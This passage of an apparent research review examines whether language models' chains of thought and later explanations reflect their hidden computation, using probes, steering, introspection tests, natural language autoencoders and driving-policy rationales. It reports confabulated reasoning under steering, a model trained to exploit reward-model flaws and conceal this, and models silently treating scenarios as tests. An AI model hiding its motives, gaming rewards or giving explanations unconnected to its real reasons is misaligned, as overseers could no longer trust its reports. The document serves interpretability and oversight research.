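Probes predicted the final answer in advance most accurately on the tasks where reasoning helped least, as expected if models work out harder answers while writing. The pattern is loose, though. On logic, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and also had the most accurate probe.

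#### Steering

A high AUC doesn't show that the model uses this direction, so Cox and colleagues intervened on it. In activation steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states while the model runs:

h′ = h + αw

A positive α pushes the answer towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". The researchers applied this push at every token after the prompt, using questions the model had originally answered correctly. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to w. Strong random pushes changed up to about half of the answers, as expected from a model reduced to guessing. But steering along w changed more answers for every model and task, and the difference was largest in the bigger models.

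The reasoning changed too. One question was whether it is plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw. The model correctly answered no without steering, but when steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered yes. Cox and colleagues call it confabulation when the reasoning includes an invented false premise that supports the new answer. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the premises were true but did not support the conclusion. One model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest.

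Another language model sorted the steered responses into these categories. It classified a sample of 200 twice, and in the first round it labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as both. It wrongly labelled the other 5 as sound. Responses with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger, so some of them probably reflect general damage to the model.

### Why this is evidence of a common cause

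Much of the evidence that an early answer drives both the reasoning and the final answer is indirect. For example, when random reasoning barely affected GPT-4's addition, researchers inferred that the answer must have come from somewhere else. Cox and colleagues instead changed a possible common cause and observed both the reasoning and the final answer. This is like lowering the atmospheric pressure and watching the barometer fall and a storm begin.

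A change in both the text and the answer isn't enough by itself, because there are two ways it could happen:

- state → text → answer. Steering makes the model write that Messi plays basketball, and the model then answers on the basis of that sentence.
- text ← state → answer. Steering affects the text and the answer by separate routes.

The Messi case fits both explanations. The sports car case fits only the second, because the text still supported the original answer, so something other than the written argument must have changed the answer. Together, the two kinds of case suggest that the same internal direction shapes what the model writes and affects the answer through a path that bypasses the text.

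An important weakness of the experiment, which Cox and colleagues acknowledge, is that they steered every token after the prompt, including the answer itself. The bypass path may therefore be only the direct effect of steering the final word. Stopping the steering just before the answer would help to test this. The results show that a direction found before the reasoning can influence both the text and the answer, but not that the state at the colon does so in an ordinary run.

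The result also may not extend to models trained to reason at length. In GPT-OSS 20B, steering changed hardly any more answers than random directions did, even on anachronisms, where the probe was still accurate. But *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports large effects in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. These models had to decide whether to call a tool, another program that could help with a request. Probes predicted the decision before the reasoning began, with an AUC above 0.9. The strongest steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and whether it pushed towards or away from a call. Steering along an unrelated direction changed none.

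In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. The model originally replied that it couldn't play music. After steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret such reasoning as justification after the fact, but one of their results suggests that it also influences the action. On one test set, steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call succeeded in 62% of cases when the model wrote reasoning and 29% when it didn't. Steering away from a tool call succeeded in 49% of cases with reasoning and 18% without. If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, leaving it out should have made little difference. However, the model also writes more tokens when it reasons, so there are more tokens at which steering can act.

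### Easy and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the whole chain of thought in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to find the final answer in three ways:

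- A probe read the hidden states so far. Probes that read a single token did little better than chance, so this one learned which tokens to give the most weight.
- The researchers cut the reasoning off, as in a truncation test, and made the model answer.
- Another language model, acting as a monitor, read the text so far and named the answer it indicated, or replied that there wasn't one yet.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On the science questions, all three started near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of an answer but keeps writing without revealing it. They measure this by comparing how fast the probe and the monitor gain accuracy, and a difference near zero means that the two improve at about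 the same rate.

| Model | Recall questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

In some cases, the gap has a simpler explanation than the show suggested by the term "performative". The monitor could identify an answer only once the text indicated one, so a chain of thought that goes through all four options before choosing one will produce a gap, even if it is a sensible way to check an early guess.

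The probe also detected real changes of mind. On a question about Python, it first predicted the answer that is right for Python 2, with confidence rising to 90%. At step 38, the reasoning turned to how Python 3 differs, and the probe's prediction changed too. Boppana and colleagues also counted moments when DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation on recall questions. These occurred in 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps in other responses. According to the abstract, such moments appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but a difference of about two to one doesn't support so strong a claim. The researchers also found that neither the shift in the probe nor the change of direction in the text consistently came first.

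Reading a hidden state doesn't change it, so the probe results alone can't show whether the text mattered. Stopping early is closer to an intervention, because it removes the rest of the reasoning. When the researchers stopped the model's reasoning as soon as the probe was confident enough and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they cut up to 80% of the tokens on recall questions and 30% on science questions, with similar accuracy. So most of the text on the recall questions wasn't needed to get the answer right, while much more of it was needed on the science questions. Lanham and colleagues saw a similar contrast between easy science questions and algebra problems.

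How early a probe can predict the answer also depends on the model's ability. On the recall questions, a probe could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answers early in the reasoning, but for a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half.

### Does steering push a model outside its normal range?

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often produce hidden states unlike any that arise naturally. Some of these differences are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others can activate pathways that are normally inactive, which may even produce the behaviour the researcher predicted. Similarly, the car that brakes when its screen shows random letters may be responding through a pathway it doesn't normally use.

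The concern applies to the steering experiments. Since w is the difference between the average "yes" state and the average "no" state, adding it once (α = 1) is enough to turn the average "no" state into the average "yes" state. Cox and colleagues used values of α from 2 to 20, including 8 in the Messi example. At high values, the models increasingly failed to give a readable answer.

Testing random directions of the same length partly answers this objection, because it shows that w does more than a general disturbance would. But w may activate an unusual pathway that a random push misses. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a stricter check. It compares the size of each disturbance with the natural variation between hidden states, then shows that an equally large disturbance at a neighbouring token has much less effect. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry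 of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves along a curved surface fitted to the model's natural states instead of pushing in a straight line.

Researchers can also remove a direction rather than add a large multiple of it. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), removing the direction for the answer changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases, for one model on one task. This is evidence that such directions affect answers, although removal can also produce unnatural states.

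### Is an early lean a decision?

A probe that predicts the final answer before the reasoning starts may be detecting a fact that the answer depends on, rather than a decision. Suppose a sentence puts an iPhone in the Second World War. The hidden state at the end of the prompt may already represent the mismatch, and the reasoning may then use it to reach the answer. A probe would predict "anachronism" almost perfectly, even though the model had so far represented only the mismatch. Cox and colleagues found some support for this. When they translated their directions into words, the results tended to be general concepts such as "impossible" rather than labels for an answer.

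*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the probability that the model would be right if it stopped now from the probability that it will be right if it continues. A probe trained on how the reasoning ends estimates the second probability. Its forecast can stay steady and confident while the answer the model would give if stopped keeps changing.

Early answers can also change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a subtly wrong version, between 52% and 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed, depending on the model, even though the probes were almost perfect on these questions. In the tool-calling experiments, the probe's readings before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time, so a sizeable minority of decisions may have changed during the reasoning.

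A stricter definition requires the preference to stay fixed. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) dates commitment from the first point where the preferred answer matches the eventual one by a clear margin and doesn't change again. By this kind of standard, the timing varies widely:

- In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models doing arithmetic could often give the right answer immediately after the prompt, but later lost it and settled only near the end of the reasoning.
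- *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that one Gemma 4 model often reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, compared with 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS 20B.
- In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the preferred action changed 6.0 times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

In that last case, an overseer who probed the agent at the start would often have found a preference that the agent later abandoned. The preference nearly always settled before a decision appeared in the text, typically 523 tokens earlier, so an overseer who relied on the text would have learned of it late.

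## Explanations written after the action

An overseer can also wait until a system has acted and then ask why. The reply can't have caused the action, because it came afterward. It can still be accurate, just as a driver can correctly explain a detour after the trip.

### What a later report has to depend on

Suppose two cars stop at a crossing while a pedestrian walks across it. One brakes because it detected the pedestrian, the other because it detected the painted stripes. A program in each car then writes a reason for the stop. If the program has only the camera image and the fact that the car stopped, it will write "stopped for a pedestrian" in both cars, since that is why cars usually stop at crossings. If it has a record of which detector triggered the brakes, it can write a different reason for each car.

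A later report is reliably accurate only if it depends on the internal state that produced the action. Let S be that state and E the explanation. With the input and the action held fixed,

P(E | X = x, do(S = s, A = a))

has to change with s. The explanation also has to name the state correctly, because a program that mixed up the two detectors would pass this test and be wrong every time.

An explanation based on a general theory of why such actions happen fails the condition. A program that assumes cars stop for pedestrians will often be right, because they usually do, but it would write the same explanation if the car had stopped because of the stripes. So would anyone else with the same theory and a view of the road. One way to test for access to the state is therefore to compare the reports with the guesses of outsiders who know the situation and the action but can't observe the state.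 If the outsiders do equally well, the reports are no evidence of access.

A language model that explains its previous answer can draw on the hidden states that led to the answer, but it can also reread the question and answer and work out a plausible reason. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations help predict its behavior slightly better than explanations from other models do. This is consistent with the model having some access to those states, but doesn't establish it.

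### People explaining their own choices

Davidson's poisoner, who is sincerely wrong about his own motive, is imaginary, but the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that such mistakes are common. In one experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly.

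In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then named products. Memorising related pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon" for the detergent Tide, raised the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. The students usually gave other reasons for their answers, for example that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

These results show that people overlook influences. To find out where their explanations come from, Nisbett and Wilson compared them with outsiders' guesses. In one study, students read a job applicant's file, rated her and reported how much various facts had affected their ratings. The researchers had varied these facts, including her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. Other students, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect a person's ratings. The reports and the guesses were nearly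 the same, and both matched the real effects only for ratings of intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves using theories they share with everyone else. On this account, a person can be right about a cause, but only because the shared theory suggests it.

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that many of these experiments required students to know something nobody could know. Each student saw only one version of the file, so a student who read about the spilled coffee couldn't know how they would have rated the same applicant without it. Wilson, Laser and Stone avoided this problem in *Judging the Predictors of One's Own Mood* (1982) by having students record their mood and possible influences on it, such as sleep and the weather, every day for five weeks. The students could compare their own good and bad days,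 but they judged what went along with their moods no more accurately than strangers who guessed. This only partly answers the objection, because moods aren't decisions.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, questioned the stockings experiment for another reason. Shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and favoured the latest one if it seemed no worse than the others. Position would then affect the choice only through the order of inspection, and shoppers could reasonably deny choosing by position. They would still be wrong to say that one pair had a better knit, because the pairs were identical.

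#### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected as if it were the one they had chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

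Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps immediately. Even counting suspicions they voiced only later, they detected no more than 26%. The rest of the time, they explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. Raters found no significant differences between explanations of real and swapped choices in how emotional, specific or certain they were.

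The earrings the man mentioned can't be why he made his choice, because he chose the other photograph. The experiment shows that people can give a convincing reason without access to a cause, and that a listener may be unable to tell. It doesn't show that people also invent their explanations of real choices. They might remember their actual reasons when they have any and make up reasons only when a trick leaves them with none.

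Poor memory or lack of interest in the task could also explain why participants missed swaps. However, they were not significantly worse at detecting swaps between similar faces, which would be the easiest to confuse. Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013) and had a trained interviewer help some participants describe how they had chosen. These participants detected 80% of the swaps. That suggests people can recover more about a choice than they usually do, although an interview might simply help them remember the face.

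### How Claude explained an addition

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar gap in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it got that, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

The researchers traced the computation by breaking the model's hidden states into features, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and estimating how each feature contributed to later ones. They found two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The model combined the two to get 95.

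An intervention in a different context supports this account. The same last-digit feature was active when the model completed academic citations, where the publication year depends on the journal's founding date and volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. If so, its explanation came from a general theory of how people add. That theory also gives the right answer, so a correct answer would not reveal that the explanation is wrong, but an incorrect one might. If the approximate path were off by ten while the last digit was right, the model would answer 85 or 105, a pattern that has little to do with the carrying described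 in its explanation.

Even on short prompts, the tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, and some of its results may be artefacts of the method. It is good evidence for the two paths, but weaker evidence that the network did no carrying anywhere.

### Can a model report its own state?

The addition example compares an explanation with a mechanism but doesn't test whether changing the mechanism would change the explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) reports experiments closer to that test. Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as "bread", to a Claude model's hidden states and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

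A second experiment resembles choice blindness. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and asked whether it had meant to write that word. Normally the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the matching concept to the hidden states before the word, the model was more likely to claim the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the difference in answers came from the hidden states. The invented reasons were still false, so a report can depend on the hidden states without being accurate.

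Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between options such as flats or loans using randomly generated weights for attributes such as natural light and quiet. The models could then report these weights with some accuracy, and further training made the reports more accurate. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from general knowledge of what people want in a flat. But they might have worked them out by considering what they would choose in various cases, without any access to the state behind a particular choice.

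*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) reports that other, earlier positive results did not hold up when compared with baselines that see only the input. It also reports that Singh and colleagues set out conditions that any claim of introspection must meet.

### What would falsify a claim of access

Eftekharizadeh proposes a standard for deciding whether an explanation uses the computation behind an answer. In the experiments, Eftekharizadeh added to each multiple-choice question a sentence reporting that an expert had picked a certain wrong option. On 2,116 questions, this made three small models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models then had to complete "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Their explanations credited the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

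This silence is ambiguous. The computation behind the explanation may never involve the expert's opinion, or it may be affected by the opinion without mentioning it. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network, and there are three common kinds of evidence that a variable matters there. Each can look convincing for reasons unrelated to that variable, so Eftekharizadeh pairs each with a control that removes the variable's identity:

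- A few components may account for most of an effect, but they may matter for any fluent text. The control is a random set of components of the same kinds in the same layers. The top components recovered 1.85 times as much of the effect as the random ones, short of the required factor of 2.
- Copying hidden states from the answer into the explanation may change the explanation, but so may any foreign state. The control is a state from a run in which the expert picked a different option. The two changed the explanation almost equally, by 0.194 and 0.189.
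- A direction in the hidden states may reveal which option the expert picked, but the explanation may not use it. One control is a direction fitted in the same way after scrambling the options.

The last control, removing a scrambled direction, made the biggest difference. In Llama-3.2-3B, it produced 61% to 76% of the effect of removing the fitted direction. Without this control, most researchers would probably have accepted the result as positive, because the fitted direction explained 95% of the variation it was meant to capture, and removing it had a clearly larger effect on the explanation than removing a random direction with similar geometry. The effect of removing the fitted direction was also tiny, at about 0.28% of the effect of actually changing the expert's choice in the prompt.

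A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test on one measure, but the size of the edits could explain the difference. The edit along the real direction was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as the edit along the random direction.

The three failures leave access "not established", but it could still exist, because each edit changed only one direction at one position and the information could have taken another route. The model could also reread the expert's opinion in the prompt while writing its explanation, which would affect the text even if the model didn't use the state behind the answer. Eftekharizadeh also acknowledges a weakness in the design. The answer stays fixed while the expert's choice changes, so the expert agrees with the answer in one version and disagrees in the other. Even a clear positive result could reflect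 this agreement rather than the option the expert named.

### Turning hidden states into text

An overseer could bypass the model's own account and have a second system describe the hidden states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such systems for several Claude models. A natural language autoencoder works in four steps:

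1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record the hidden state h at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers.
2. A second model, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs an estimate of the state, AR(z).
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the squared distance ‖h − AR(z)‖² small, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same distance.

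Both extra models start as copies of the target, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Before the main training, they practise on summaries that Claude wrote of ordinary texts. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Always guessing the average hidden state, h̄, scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training.

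#### What good reconstruction proves

A high score shows that the description carries a lot of information about the hidden state in a form the reconstructor can use. But the text could still be a code that only the reconstructor can read. In some early runs without the practice summaries, the text turned into gibberish while the score rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished systems for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

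During training, the descriptions also became more useful for predicting facts that the hidden state should contain, such as a user's occupation. But a language model given only the original text would probably do well on the same tests. Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the target model uses the information in its state.

#### What editing the text adds

Editing the description can help show this. When the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ends the second with "rabbit". The description of the hidden state at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's hidden state. When the change was large enough, the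 model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This might show only that a vector built from the word "mouse" makes the model write "mouse". A second experiment avoids that problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description so that even numbers were penalized instead, and the model gave odd numbers far more often than it did after a random push. The edit didn't specify which number to write, so the result suggests that a representation of the reward influenced the choice.

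The evidence has two weaknesses. First, the behaviour depends on small details of the setup, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. Second, the reconstructor has learned to turn text into hidden states, so it might produce an effective push towards "penalty" even if the original description was wrong about the state. Applying the same push at tokens whose descriptions don't mention rewards would help test this.

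#### Where false details appear

The descriptions often contain false statements. For the couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

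The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved, so a better reconstruction score doesn't mean fewer of them. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

These checks cover only claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. An overseer needs the claims about the model's own processing, which are harder to check, though other evidence is sometimes available. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before any Russian appeared. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response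 in the original language.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also examines whether the model represents a situation as a test without writing so. It reports signs of this in the descriptions of hidden states for 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Shifting the hidden states towards or away from a representation of being tested changed the descriptions accordingly, even on benchmarks where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The descriptions therefore depend on the state, as an accurate report must, but they can miss things. In a blackmail scenario, the model's own text mentioned the possibility of a test more often than the descriptions did, and even the descriptions of tokens next to such a remark left it out.

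### Whose knowledge does the description contain?

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so it may describe what it knows rather than what the target model's hidden state contains. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* using two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into an existing model, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about hidden states.

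They first repeated a popular test, with questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3, LIT answered 64% correctly on average. A model given only the original text, without hidden states, also scored 64%. With Ministral, another small model, the text-only approach scored 68% and LIT scored 61%. Success on this test is therefore not evidence that a method extracts anything from the hidden states beyond what the input text contains.

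Li and colleagues then invented people with fictional countries, foods and games, and controlled which model learned about them. Each range below covers six kinds of fact.

| Which model learned the facts | LIT | Patchscopes | What a faithful description would score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0% | 0% | high |
| Both models | 15–33% | 18–47% | high |
| Only the describer | 12–45% | 24–50% | 0% |

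The describers did about as well when the target had no information about these people as when it had the facts. Some answers may have been correct by chance, because each kind of fact in the last two rows had ten or fewer possible values, but those answers would not have come from the target either.

In another version, the researchers taught the target model facts that went against the usual associations of people's names. Descriptions of the model's hidden states matched those associations better than the facts it had learned. People's reports in the job applicant study had the same fault, since they followed a shared theory instead of what had influenced them.

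These experiments did not include natural language autoencoders, whose training does penalise uninformative descriptions of the hidden state. But the same doubt applies to one of their main successes. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its responses, and to hide this. Anthropic reports that AI agents investigating the model found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder, and in less than 3% without one. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had the same hidden knowledge in its own weights and may have drawn on that rather than on the hidden state. This may not matter to an investigator who wants to know whether a model has a secret, since the secret is in the model either way, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the motive was active when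 the model took a particular action.

Demand for such tools is growing because models can do more without writing their reasoning down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without using its chain of thought. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its work towards safety uses that could produce results within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect hidden states directly. Natural language autoencoders still take too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript, and Anthropic warns that their descriptions can be wrong. Its researchers look for themes in the descriptions rather than rely on single claims, and try to confirm their findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

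## Robots and self-driving cars that explain their movements

When the action is a movement, anyone can compare it with the rationale, for example by checking whether a car that writes "turn right" then turns right. But developers often build agreement between the two into the training data, so a match is weak evidence that the text steers the car.

### Where the rationales come from

A policy is the program that chooses a robot's movements. Many developers start with a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, and train it to imitate recordings of people driving a car or operating a robot arm. Some policies output a movement as a series of tokens. Others have a separate component, the action head, which reads the model's hidden states and gradually refines random numbers into a smooth movement.

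To train a policy to reason, developers attach a text to each moment of a recording. The policy learns to write the text before reproducing the movement that came next in the recording. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), the texts give a plan, the current step, the positions of objects and the robot's gripper, and the direction of the next movement.

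The recordings show what people did but not why, so another model usually writes the explanations afterwards. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a dataset called DriveMind from about 50,000 moments of real driving. They gave GPT-4.1 the camera images, a description of the lanes, traffic lights and nearby objects, and the path that the human driver then took. GPT-4.1 had to explain the driver's decision without revealing that it had been given the path. The prompt asked for a "predictive" tone and ruled out phrases such as "according to the future". Reviewers checked about 5,000 of the explanations, partly to see whether the reasoning matched the driver's path, and rejected two.

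In these data, the movement influenced the text, even though the text comes first in every training example. GPT-4.1 had no access to the driver's thoughts, so if a driver changed lanes out of habit while a slow lorry happened to be ahead, it would probably give the lorry as the reason. A policy that learns from such texts learns to write explanations that fit the movements, but nothing in the process ensures that they give the driver's actual reasons, let alone the policy's.

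Some developers try to keep the recording from influencing the text. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini videos of a simulated robot arm but told it to write the plan from the task alone, "without examining the video", and to use the video only to find when each step ended. This is a weaker safeguard than withholding the video, because Gemini could still have based the plan on the video.

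A policy can also learn to use its text because the text was written in hindsight. Suppose a driver reaches a fork in an empty road and goes left. A text written afterwards gives the direction, which the camera image doesn't show, so a policy in training will predict the movement better if it uses the text. The text doesn't offer this advantage if the policy's other inputs already reveal the movement.

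### Driving with the reasoning removed or replaced

In DriveMind, the other inputs reveal a great deal. The policy receives the car's current speed and acceleration, its recent path and its navigation goal as text. Song and colleagues trained several versions of a model with seven billion parameters, each with some inputs or the reasoning left out, and tested them on 200 scenarios of each of 14 types. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's. For the closed-loop score, the policy drives in a simulator where the other road users don't react to it. These are the results for planning three seconds ahead:

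| Inputs | Writes reasoning | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and all vehicle data | yes | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.15% |
| Images and all vehicle data | no | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| All vehicle data, no images | no | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.45% |
| Images and vehicle data without the recent path | yes | 82.8 | 87.9 | 5.09% |
| Images only | yes | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.58% |

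Leaving out the reasoning made almost no difference to the scores, while leaving out the vehicle data lowered them sharply. The policy without images did as well as the one with images. This result reflects the test as much as the policies, because a car's recent motion and its destination are usually enough to predict its path over three seconds.

Each row is a separately trained policy, so the table shows that learning to write reasoning did not improve the driving. The first policy's driving may still have depended on its text, just as a student who needs paper to work out sums may get the same marks as one who does them in their head.

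In a further experiment, Song and colleagues tested this dependence directly by letting the policy write its reasoning, replacing the final decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and then having the policy generate the path. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. The policy would presumably have driven much worse if it had followed the substituted decisions. However, the rest of the reasoning was unchanged and may have outweighed the new decision. The scores also measure driving quality, not how much the substitution changed each path.

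In another test, the researchers kept the car's current state but mirrored the sideways part of its recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the policy, a version with extra reinforcement learning, still wrote correct reasons for turning left but planned a right turn. The recent path therefore affected the movement without going through the text.

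Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, changed the whole rationale instead of one line. They used a scene in which a car accelerates straight through a green light, and replaced the model's reasoning with each of five alternatives:

- A pedestrian is approaching the crossing, so be cautious.
- The light has turned red, so brake immediately.
- Accelerate through the junction.
- Turn left.
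- Turn right.

With the camera images available, all four models tested produced nearly the same path each time, whereas a model that followed its text would have produced five different paths. Without images, the driving model OpenREAD began to respond to the rationales, and it responded more strongly when the car's recent motion was also hidden. Alpamayo 1.5, another driving model, never responded. The other two, both general vision-language models, produced meaningless paths without images.

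The test covered only one scene, and the researchers judged the paths by eye. The rationales also contradicted the camera images. When a light is green on camera but red in the rationale, relying on the camera may be correct, so the test doesn't show how the text would affect the path if the images were ambiguous. OpenREAD's behaviour suggests that it can use the text as a backup when it has no usable images.

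Alpamayo 1.5 is an especially useful case because, according to Chembu and colleagues, its training rewarded movements that matched its reasoning. A policy can earn that reward by letting the text control the movement, or by learning to predict its own movement and describe it.

### Training a policy to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues also studied the Alpamayo models. They compared versions from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes, and found that the planned path often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Their strict form of faithfulness requires a policy to work as a chain:

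scene → description → justification → decision → movement

Each stage depends only on the one before it, so the scene affects the movement only through the text. Foutter and colleagues consider this chain generally impractical to optimise directly, so they check five pairs of stages for consistency. Four are pairs of adjacent stages, such as the decision and the movement. The fifth pairs the justification with the movement, in case the movement fits the decision but not the justification.

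They prove that a policy with this chain structure always passes all five checks if the judge of consistency makes no mistakes. Each stage gets all its information from the previous one, so its content must be traceable to the previous one. The converse is false, because a policy can write a fully consistent text while computing the movement directly from the camera image.

Foutter and colleagues' proof also assumes that each stage follows from the meaning of the one before, which their mediation formula doesn't state. This assumption excludes, for example, a car wired to turn left whenever it reads "turn right". The text completely controls that car's movement, but the two never agree. Without the assumption, consistency between the text and the movement is neither sufficient nor necessary for the text to have caused the movement.

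The researchers built a critic called Pinocchio to make consistency a training reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each pair in a large set of reasoning texts as consistent or inconsistent, and a small vision-language model learned to reproduce the labels. Gemini's labels matched the majority view of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the pair. The critic's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent cases and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, was 87%.

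They then used reinforcement learning to train several policies from the same starting point on scenes from the United States, and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The path error is the average distance between the policy's path and the human driver's.

| Reward | Path error | All five pairs consistent | Decision fits movement | Justification fits movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 6.12 | 27.7% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
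| Accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Reasoning that matches the expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Text that predicts the final answer | 5.55 | 25.0% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| Accurate path and the critic's approval | 4.32 | 61.4% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

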